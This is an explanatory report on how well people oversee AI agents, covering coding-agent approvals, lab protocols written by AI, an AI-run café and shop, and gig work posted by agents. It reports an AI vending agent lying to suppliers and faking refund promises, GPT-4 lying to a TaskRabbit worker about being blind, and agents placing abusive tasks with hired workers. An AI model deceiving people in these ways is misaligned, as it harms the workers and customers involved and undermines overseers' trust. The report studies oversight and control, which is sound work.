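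Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could make future agents harder to oversee. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired people approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training may produce agents that write more such plans, whether or not the plans are good. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it.

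One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages to assess, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow and authorise as they happen. The Claude Code figures suggest that many people have adapted by checking less, which may be sensible for routine commands but leaves them less prepared for the rare dangerous one.

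In response to a second objection, Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and records would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because tired people may not read them and an explanation can be wrong. They propose that people record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, take compulsory breaks and regularly do the work without AI. Agents could also group related actions, so that people review them together and less often.

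The results from He and colleagues are a reason to test such measures before relying on them. Participants worked harder when they had more control, and they damaged good plans about as readily as they repaired a bad one.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people notice. Airport security services similarly insert images of dangerous objects into X-rays of baggage, and Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command used much the same method. A company could plant errors to find out how many approvals its reviewers can handle before they stop catching mistakes.

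## Laboratory workers following AI-written protocols

A developer who doubts an agent's code can often test it in seconds, but testing a laboratory procedure takes materials, equipment, sometimes several days, and skills that are hard to put in writing. Laboratory workers do handle the materials themselves, though, so an experienced biologist might recognise a dangerous ingredient or an absurd quantity before starting, and will usually find out soon afterwards whether the procedure worked.

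### Scientists testing GPT-5's ideas

In 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio asked the language model GPT-5 to improve a method for molecular cloning, which joins pieces of DNA and copies them inside bacteria. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the method's first stage in each of five rounds. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew and uploaded the data. GPT-5 received the best results before proposing the next batch. It also proposed 13 versions of the second stage, all at once.

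The two companies chose the goal, the starting method and some limits on what GPT-5 could suggest. Once the rounds began, the scientists had almost no say in what to test, although the laboratory did postpone reactions that needed ingredients it did not have in stock. OpenAI used the same instructions each time and allowed no human input beyond clarifying questions, because it wanted to be sure that any good idea came from the model. It therefore deliberately excluded the judgement that would have made the scientists overseers.

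Most of the safety precautions came before the first reaction. OpenAI says it used a harmless biological system, kept the task narrow and evaluated the model's behaviour. It does not describe a safety review of individual proposals or mention any proposal that the scientists refused. They could presumably have refused a dangerous proposal, and people at a biosecurity company may be better than most at recognising one. But there may have been no dangerous proposals, so the experiment cannot show how often the scientists would have caught them.

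The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original method from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from the second stage. Its best version alone gave a 36-fold improvement, compared with 2.6-fold for the first stage. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that Miles Wang, who worked on the project at OpenAI, called the result a novel improvement but not a foundational breakthrough.

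That second-stage version handled the cells in a way that biologists generally avoid because the cells are fragile. A careful technician with permission to correct the protocol might well have removed that step. An instruction that breaks with normal practice may be a mistake or a discovery, and the technician may be unable to tell which without trying it. Trying it risks little in a harmless system, but a technician working with a dangerous organism would have much better reason to refuse.

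A single test can also mislead. The scientists measured each reaction only once in the early rounds, and when they retested the eight best, many showed smaller improvements. OpenAI suspects that results from one family of reactions varied so much that a single lucky one could carry it into the next round. The scientists may have followed every instruction and counted every colony correctly, but they needed repeated tests to tell real improvements from lucky results.

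### What a robot did and did not need people for

Red Queen Bio also worked with Robot on Rails on a robot that could carry out a protocol written in plain English. When the robot ran one of GPT-5's protocols, it grew only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did, but the protocol still showed a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard method, close to the 2.39-fold improvement the scientists measured. The robot's poorer technique seems to have reduced the yield of both methods by a similar proportion, so OpenAI could still find out which protocol worked better without relying on the scientists' judgement.

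In a second project, machines did most of the lab work. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Before each run, software checked that the robots could physically carry out the design.

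GPT-5 designed 480 plates, each a tray with hundreds of tiny wells, and two had basic flaws, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. A unit conversion error left one plate with only two sugars, and it produced no protein. A technician mixing that plate by hand would probably have noticed that nearly all the ingredients were missing.

The robots still depended on skilled people. Early in the project, repeat measurements on the same plate sometimes differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff adjusted the ingredients by hand and brought the typical difference down to 17%. OpenAI says the work still needs experienced operators to handle practical details. These staff improved how the experiments were carried out, but it is unclear whether any of them also reviewed what GPT-5 was trying to make.

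### Who decides whether the idea is sound

In those projects, people set the goal and GPT-5 looked for a better way to reach it. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that also chose the hypothesis. FutureHouse, the research organisation that built Robin, announced the work in May 2025, and Nature published it in May 2026. The team asked Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

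Robin reviewed the literature and suggested that patients might benefit if certain retinal cells became better at engulfing material around them. It then picked candidate drugs, and human researchers tested ten of them on cells. Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment and chose a second set of drugs. The researchers found that ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, had the strongest effect.

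Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin generated all the hypotheses, chose all the experiments and analyzed all the data, while people did the physical work. But the accompanying paper, *Robin* (2025), acknowledges that the data-analysis agent relied heavily on instructions from experts in the field.

Someone running these tests could see whether a drug made the cells engulf more, but not whether it would save anyone's sight or whether the hypothesis was the best one to pursue. A specialist in eye disease might have had a view on both before the first test. FutureHouse's researchers may have had a specialist's knowledge too, but it would have come from their training and reading, and a technician could have run the same tests without it.

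In other projects, scientists have reviewed the AI's proposals before laboratory work began. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposed drugs and drug combinations for a form of leukaemia, while expert scientists guided the work and prioritised the laboratory experiments. The scientists could reject an idea for weak reasoning before anyone spent time testing it.

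People also chose which proposals to pursue from the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents from Stanford. Pak, one of the project's scientists, told The Stanford Daily in *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* that the agents lack information about a laboratory's equipment and its staff's interests. The scientists therefore had to interpret the recommendations and pick the ones they found interesting. This filters the proposals, but a scientist who picks the most interesting one has not necessarily considered whether it is safe. Pak's colleague Swanson said that the agents were "too agreeable with each other", so adding more AI reviewers would not easily fill this gap.

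A reviewer and a technician can catch different errors. The technician may notice that a bottle is mislabelled, that a quantity would overflow the tube or that the cells look sick, while the reviewer can ask why anyone would want the product and what else could explain the data. For example, after GPT-5's first-stage protocol succeeded, scientists ran it again without its new ingredients to check that the improvement did not come only from other changes in the procedure. To choose that test, they had to understand GPT-5's explanation and how it might be wrong. In a small laboratory the same person may do both jobs, but an employer who hires someone only to follow the protocol still needs someone to review it.

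### 153 beginners and a hard set of tasks

All these projects used trained scientists or robots. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested what beginners could do with an AI system's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial compared 77 people who could use language models and the internet with 76 who could use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

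Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three core tasks represented the main skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, so the trial matters to people worried about biological weapons. The researchers used harmless materials, kept the tasks biologically unconnected and had safety officers watch throughout. They also turned off the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

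Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out the method, find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work without technical help. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met a standard set in advance. The main measure, or primary endpoint, was the share of participants who succeeded at all three core tasks.

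| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well compared with the other group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped people finish.

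The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on most intermediate steps, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

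The low success rates in both groups show that beginners are far from carrying out a protocol perfectly. Even with the right instructions, they may contaminate the cells or measure the wrong volume. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some of these skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. Across the two groups, 26 participants assembled the DNA and 23 produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about four people would have managed both, but at least nine did. They may have been more skilful or simply attended more sessions. Either way, the average beginner's result is weak evidence of what the most capable beginners can do.

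### Did participants notice wrong advice?

Nobody measured how often participants caught the models' errors. Hong and colleagues recorded participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. A member of the trial team, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed as an unsolved problem how to find the models' wrong advice in hundreds of pages. Researchers would have to solve that before they could count how many errors participants caught.

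The trial provides some indirect evidence. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Some may have ordered what the model recommended without realising it was wrong, while others may have suspected a mistake but not known what to order instead. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

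Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI group had evidently learned something from experience, and all participants had started with four hours of training that included how to deal with false answers from AI. Still, someone can trust a model less overall without knowing which of its instructions to doubt.

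Participants assembling DNA could also have it sequenced and get the results within a day. The results would show if they had made the wrong DNA but would be less useful for finding out why, since the cause could be the model's advice, the wrong material or a handling mistake. A beginner whose experiment fails has good reason to blame themselves first.

### The button that was not there

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory came closer to showing people confronting a wrong instruction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

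While preparing the study, the researchers let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. This confused the volunteers, which suggests they noticed the mismatch, but the researchers do not say how many concluded that ChatGPT was wrong. Anyone can see that a button is missing, but a wrong choice of material is much harder for a beginner to spot, because the bottle exists and its label matches the instruction.

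On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT o1 and one without it completed all three days. With groups this small, a gap at least that large in favour of the AI group would occur about 26% of the time if AI made no difference. After second attempts, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. These success rates are far higher than Active Site's, but the Los Alamos volunteers had a shorter task, received the correct materials, and had an expert's help when they got stuck.

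A final laboratory test confirmed the protein for only three of the four people with AI and two of the three without AI, so one person in each group had passed every daily check but had no detectable protein. The main daily check was whether the bacteria had grown overnight, and bacteria can grow without making the protein. A person who judged the plan by each day's results would have thought it was going well.

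### Lack of skill is a barrier, but a poor safeguard

When a beginner fails to complete a dangerous protocol, the failure prevents harm, but it is not an interception because the beginner has not judged whether the protocol is harmful. Suppose that beginners can complete 6% of difficult protocols, whether harmful or useful. Their lack of skill would then block 94% of both kinds. Training, better instructions or a good robot would raise both completion rates and so reduce this protection. This matters if an AI system uses laboratory helpers who do not know what they are making, since more competent helpers would make that scenario more dangerous unless they were also better at asking what the work was for.

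The outcome of a reaction also reveals little about its purpose. If skilled workers can get 70% of both harmful and harmless protocols to work, then success and failure each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither is evidence that a protocol is harmful or harmless. Colony counts, like the needles at Oak Ridge, help people run a process but don't show whether they should run it.

The same limit applies when nobody intends any harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an AI system may carry out a protocol, get a valid measurement and draw a consistent conclusion while asking the wrong research question. When a reaction succeeds, people have a reason to start the next round instead of stopping to look for a fault, as they would after a failure.

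Some materials are harmless separately but hazardous when combined. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that studies with beginners avoid any such set of materials, even when the protocol never calls for combining them. Someone who knows the chemistry and the biology has to apply this rule to the whole list of materials before the work begins, because a beginner reading one step at a time could not.

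## Café and shop staff managed by an AI agent

Many of the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial probably knew too little to recognise bad advice from an AI system. In April 2026, the start-up Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a few experienced baristas and shop assistants, who know their work well. It opened a gift shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an agent called Luna as manager. An agent called Mona manages its café in Stockholm and went live on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026).

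Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving them real money and businesses to run. Most accounts of the agents' mistakes come from the company or from reporters who visited. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. Funny mistakes make good publicity, so the company may be more willing to publish those than dull or serious ones. The two businesses together have only a handful of staff, too few to estimate how often people catch an AI manager's errors.

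### What the agents decided and what people did

Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. It designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It consults the lab, which it calls the Board, when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

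The shop's staff greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* reports that they get their directions through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Mona, the AI agent that runs a Swedish café, has a similar job. It arranged the café's electricity, internet and permits, found suppliers and hired baristas, who make the coffee and serve customers. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish café* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona also uses Slack and often messages staff outside working hours, which is frowned on in Sweden.

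Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Shop staff who question Luna therefore probably risk less than one-off workers without employment protection. It is less clear who employs the baristas, though Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

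Other people oversee the agents from outside the shop and café. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when it breaks a rule, and lab staff can then step in through Slack. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov, 2026) describes a woman from Andon Labs who lives near the café and looks after the till and technical problems. She rarely visits, because Mona is meant to manage without her.

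### Eggs, napkins and bread

In the café's first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), staff told Mona that they could not cook the eggs, and it suggested the high-speed oven. They replied that the eggs would probably explode.

The baristas could catch this error because they knew from their trade how eggs behave when heated quickly, which Mona either didn't know or failed to apply. They also worked in the kitchen, so they knew which oven Mona meant and that there was no stove to use instead. They could reply to Mona on the same channel that the instruction came through. A cook following a printed recipe could have refused to put the eggs in the oven, but could not have told the recipe's author to change it.

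The baristas also had the advantage that nobody could cook the eggs without them. Mona had bought the eggs without help from staff, and nobody stopped that order. The café's other recorded errors also differ in how early staff could see them.

| Mona's error | When staff could first see it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the high-speed oven for eggs | Before anyone cooked them | Staff objected |
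| Having sandwiches made in advance | When unsold ones went bad | A barista objected, and Mona agreed to stop |
| Ordering 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves | Probably on delivery | The café was left with them |
| Missing bakeries' ordering deadlines | Probably when no bread came | Staff took sandwiches off the menu |
| Booking a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery | Unclear | The driver had no key or door code |
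| Booking an event for 150 people | Unclear, as Mona forgot to tell them | Unclear |

Brooks does not report when the baristas learned of the napkins and gloves, but Mona dealt with suppliers itself, so they probably found out when the boxes arrived. Anyone who had worked in a tiny café could have recognised that 6,000 napkins were too many if they had seen the order before Mona placed it. In the formula for catching a harmful step, the chance that the harm showed was close to zero until Mona had committed the money, so the baristas' experience could not help.

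Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, told Brooks that Mona's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, probably caused the ordering problems. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona no longer has a memory of placing it. Suppose a supplier takes three days to deliver and each order drops out by the next morning. Mona could order the same tomatoes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday before the first tins arrived on Thursday. A barista who complained when they arrived would prevent a fourth order but not the first three. Showing staff each order before it went out would be much more useful, at least while there were few enough orders to read properly.

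The missed bread deadlines were harder for staff to notice because nothing strange was delivered. A barista could have reminded Mona, but only if they knew the bakery's deadline and knew that Mona had not yet ordered. Once the bread failed to arrive, staff could only change the menu so that customers did not order sandwiches the café could not make.

The baristas put the stranger purchases made by Mona, the AI manager, on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". The shelf is one of the few physical records of an AI manager's mistakes, but it leaves out any bad orders that the baristas may have talked Mona out of. It therefore probably makes the staff look worse at catching errors than they were.

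#### Mistakes that staff would not see at all

The napkins were an honest mistake that anyone could recognise immediately. Luna made a less obvious one when it paid women at the shop $2 an hour less than a man it had hired, according to Success. The gap may have had another reason, such as experience, but a worker who knew only her own wage would have had no cause to ask. Someone who could compare all the wages, such as a person running the payroll at Andon Labs, could have noticed it much more easily.

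An agent can also mislead people outside the business. In an earlier Andon Labs vending machine test, which Brooks describes as a simulation, an agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Someone hired to fill a real machine under such an agent could work for months without seeing those messages. Most of the evidence from the café and shop is about blunders, and staff who are good at spotting blunders may not catch an agent that hides what it is doing.

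### Staff who knew what to do but could not do it

Two visitors from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy something from the shop in June 2026. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised them to, The Next Web reports. The visitors then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent them payment links that did not work. The mugs they bought arrived broken.

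The employee could presumably see the problem and knew how a shop normally solves it. They needed permission to do something Luna had not arranged, so being free to refuse instructions would not have helped. A rule that staff may take card payments whenever Luna is offline would have been enough if someone had written it before the agent failed.

Mona's staff had more room to make suggestions. In *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak told Farrant that Mona was "surprisingly a good boss". He could voice his opinions and add items to the menu, and he preferred the job to his earlier ones in other cafés. But Mona still controlled spending. When Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate, according to Nextgov.

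Mona was easy to talk to but unreliable. Staff told reporters that it forgot their holiday requests and for a time asked them to put business expenses on their own credit cards, according to Happy Mag. A barista can recognise the second request as improper without knowing the café's wider plans, but may find it awkward to refuse the manager who sets the shifts.

Mona, the agent the baristas had learned to work with, first ran on Google's Gemini, but by June Andon Labs had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak found the earlier version flexible, while the later one double-checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. Staff learn from experience which of a manager's instructions need a second look, and some of that experience may no longer apply if the lab replaces the model under the same name.

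At the shop, one employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He complained that Luna did not run the shop profitably, which an employee can notice without having any say over what the shop sells. The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which cites a TIME investigation.

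Felix Carson, who also works there, was much less happy. "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work," he told TIME, as quoted in Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. Guaranteed pay makes it safer for staff to question an order, but those who need the job may still keep quiet.

Luna can also watch the staff through still images from a security camera. After it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said this felt "dystopian", according to a Claw Times summary of an NBC News report. The staff have no comparable view of Luna's emails and orders, so in this respect they are less able to oversee the agent than it is to oversee them.

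### How Luna came to dismiss an employee

In July 2026, the AI agent Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs announced the dismissal in August as the first known case of an AI boss firing a person. Perrigo (2026) first reported it for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. Andon Labs' logs show that people played a large part in the decision.

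Luna had written an attendance policy that allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and reduced hours or dismissal for further lateness, but it then lost track of the policy. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes a message in which Luna told the employee not to rush because the shop would open when they got there. The employee had promised to arrive at 10:45 but clocked in at 11:08. On another day, a Sunday, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

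Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, noting that no earlier formal step was on file. A lab employee replied that several conversations about lateness had taken place offline, and asked Luna to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this reply. Petersson admitted to TIME that the question was leading. The Next Web reports that Luna had been issuing warnings for months, which appears to conflict with Luna's statement that no formal step was on file.

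People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had suggested giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it. The lab staff could see the attendance record and the policy, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, could have refused. Petersson said the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but thought this one was fair.

The case is a weak test of human review, though. The reviewers had already hinted at the answer they wanted, so Luna's agreement gave them little new information. Suppose, using invented figures, that Luna would follow such a hint in 90% of cases where dismissal was fair and 80% of cases where it was not. A recommendation to dismiss would then be only 1.1 times as likely when dismissal was fair. Lab staff who treated it as a second opinion would mostly be getting their own opinion back. The UCSF doctor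 and pharmacist had a similar problem, since both expected to see the number 160.

The dismissal may still have been right. The employee had been late for about three-quarters of the shifts, and Carson agreed that a human manager would probably have acted sooner. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models and concluded that the most advanced would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. If the replays included the lab's leading question, they show little about what those models would do on their own.

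Luna remained lenient after the lab's reminder. News Anyway describes a separate incident in July, when an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on a newer model, recorded "no issue".

### Checks by people outside the business

Mona also applied to the Stockholm police for a permit to put tables outside. The police's online service did not require BankID, the electronic identification most Swedes use, so no person had to sign in. Mona attached its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. Mona later got the permit.

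The police were well placed to catch the error because they did not work for Mona, checked applications as part of their job, and could withhold the café's permit until they were satisfied. The baristas had no such control over the napkin order. But the police had to spend time correcting a drawing that someone at the café could have checked against the view from the door.

Suppliers also had to deal with Mona's mistakes. When it noticed a wrong order, it often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. Claw Times reported that the painter of the shop's mural finished the job but complained that the people behind such AI experiments were serving only themselves.

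Willison thinks it is unethical to run experiments that take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. He wants the operators to keep a human in control of any agent action that affects outsiders. Under his rule, someone at Andon Labs would have looked at the sketch before it went to the police.

Andon Labs is sceptical of that kind of protection. Its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*), reads, "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The company instead works on AI control, which aims to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it misbehaves. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on its vending machines, describes monitoring the company's agents for deception and attempts to gain power, as well as for smaller problems such as inappropriate emails.

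Good evidence supports part of the company's view. The baristas could not stop orders they did not see, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A person who had to approve every message from thousands of AI-run cafés would probably do no better. Yet Andon Labs relies on people in its own shop. Its staff respond to alerts, and they reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out.

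Following Willison's rule would also take fairly little time at this scale. If Luna sent 40 messages a day to outsiders and each took a minute to check, the work would take 40 minutes a day. Those numbers are only a guess. A minute might be enough to question an order for 6,000 napkins but not to discover that a sketch of a pavement was wrong, because the reviewer would have to go outside and look, or ask a barista.

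## Gig workers hired by AI agents

The baristas at the Stockholm café took instructions from the same AI manager every day and learned which ones to question. A person who takes a single errand from an AI agent may deal with it for half an hour and never hear from it again. People can find such errands on RentAHuman, a website that Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. Nearly 600,000 people had registered to work there by March, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026).

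### How a task reaches a worker

An agent's owner first connects it to the site through an API, a set of commands that lets one program operate another, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. The agent can then search for people by location, skill and hourly rate, and message one of them or post a task that people can apply for. According to RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, the client can choose the worker or let the agent do it. The payment stays in escrow, out of both sides' reach, until the worker sends proof such as a photo. Becher describes agents that check this proof and release the money automatically, so a client may never read the instructions or the result.

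People can also post tasks by hand, and a person may be controlling an agent that posts a task. Becher cites a Wired journalist who found start-up founders closely directing bots that were supposed to be acting on their own.

Before applying, a worker can see the price, the category, the number of places and whatever the client has written about the task. The home page instructions for clients cover the task, the location and the proof they want, but not the reason for the task.

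Clients can learn much more about workers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised on 31 May 2026, all but one on RentAHuman. About 31% asked for proof of the worker's identity and 37% for a photo.

### The TaskRabbit worker who asked

Workers can ask who is hiring them and why, but the answer may be false. OpenAI's 2023 report on its language model GPT-4 describes a safety test in which the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

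GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but the testers, whose group later became METR, set the task, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for it. RentAHuman has since automated much of what they did by hand.

The worker asked a sensible question but had no way to check the answer. A dishonest client could give the same reply as an honest one with poor eyesight, so the reply was weak evidence of honesty. A single conversation can't show how often workers become suspicious or how often a lie satisfies them.

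### What 303 postings contained

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman's first weeks. On 20 February, they downloaded the 303 postings then visible to the public. Identifiers assigned by the site showed that 204 had come through the ordinary web page and 99 (33%) through programmatic channels (52 through the API and 47 through MCP).

Two researchers independently judged whether each posting posed a security risk. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). If they still disagreed after discussing a posting, they counted it as harmless. They sorted the risky postings into six categories: account fraud, impersonation, information gathering, social media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. The median price across all postings, including harmless ones,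 was $25 per worker.

High agreement means the coders applied similar standards, but they could still both be wrong about what a posting was for. An agent called Clawdia asked for someone to meet a man at a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink, and both coders marked the request as risky. It could have been a test of something more sinister, a publicity stunt or an ordinary request for a drink. The coders had to judge it from the text, much as a worker would.

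Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules that looked for certain words or for combinations such as many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 postings, of which the coders had judged 51 abusive and one harmless. The six categories add up to only 35 postings, so the other 16 are unexplained. About 12% or 17% of the postings were abusive, depending on which total is right.

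The rules may be less accurate than their single false alarm suggests. The researchers wrote them after reading and labelling the same 303 postings, so the result does not show how well the rules would work on new ones. They also did not count obvious spam and test postings as false alarms, and they acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid the rules. Still, some of the abuse was crude enough for a keyword search to find, and a worker who read those postings could probably have recognised it too.

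### A label that said "human" almost every time

Each posting carried a label for the type of client, but the label was almost useless for identifying postings from programmatic channels. Of the 303 postings, 300 were labeled "human", including all 99 from programmatic channels. A worker who knew these overall figures would have put the chance that a posting came through a programmatic channel at 32.7% before seeing the "human" label and 33.0% after.

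An ad's text was sometimes a better clue than its label to whether an agent had posted it. One agent advertised for someone to design it a robot body and wrote, "I need a body." By the end of May, more of the labels also named an agent or bot.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Labelled "human" | 300 | 676 |
| Labelled as an agent or bot | 0 | 72 |
| Other labels | 3 | 31 |
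| Already cancelled | 50 | 404 |

The two samples are not directly comparable, because YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other postings that did not request a task. Clients or the platform supplied the May labels, and nobody verified them. The 72 postings came from 20 displayed names, so a few busy clients could account for much of any apparent difference between agents and people.

Even if a client were correctly labeled as an AI agent, workers still wouldn't know the aim of its tasks. In February, one automated system posted seven tasks asking people to phone a public library, confirm details such as its opening hours and send the answers to a web address. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that checking opening hours looks harmless whatever the client plans to do with the answer. Human clients can hide their aims just as easily, so changing the label from "human" to "AI agent" would mainly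 give workers another reason to ask what a task is for.

### How much was automated, and how much got done

When software posts a task, a person may still have chosen it. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs that software had sent many of the 99 tasks. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some instructions told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests that nobody had read them carefully. But a person with a list of tasks and a short script could also post that quickly. The timing is good evidence that software sent the tasks, but much weaker evidence that software decided what they were for.

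An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a code editor, posted seven design and programming jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant might hire people this way without the developer realising, although they could not rule out that a person was directing the account.

Few of the tasks seem to have led to a recorded hire. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places because some sought hundreds of people for the same small job. The paper says at one point that 295 postings were filled or partly filled, but 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. Its breakdown suggests that the 295 were places rather than postings, so about 2.4% of places would have been filled. Becher reports Tani's figure of more than 5,500 completed jobs by March, which is fewer than one for every 100 registered workers.

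The records may also miss some of the work. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 recorded no hires. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients often collect free work at the application stage. A posting could also be marked as completed with no hires because the client changed their mind or hired someone elsewhere, and one trial is not enough to tell which is more common.

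Neither study measured how often workers refused a task because it seemed wrong. The February postings had about 569,000 views, and the paper gives two application totals, roughly 30,000 and 51,000. By either count, most views did not lead to an application, but people pass over jobs for many reasons, such as pay or distance. One posting in the account-fraud category still drew 87 applications, three times the median for all postings, although it had 15 places to fill.

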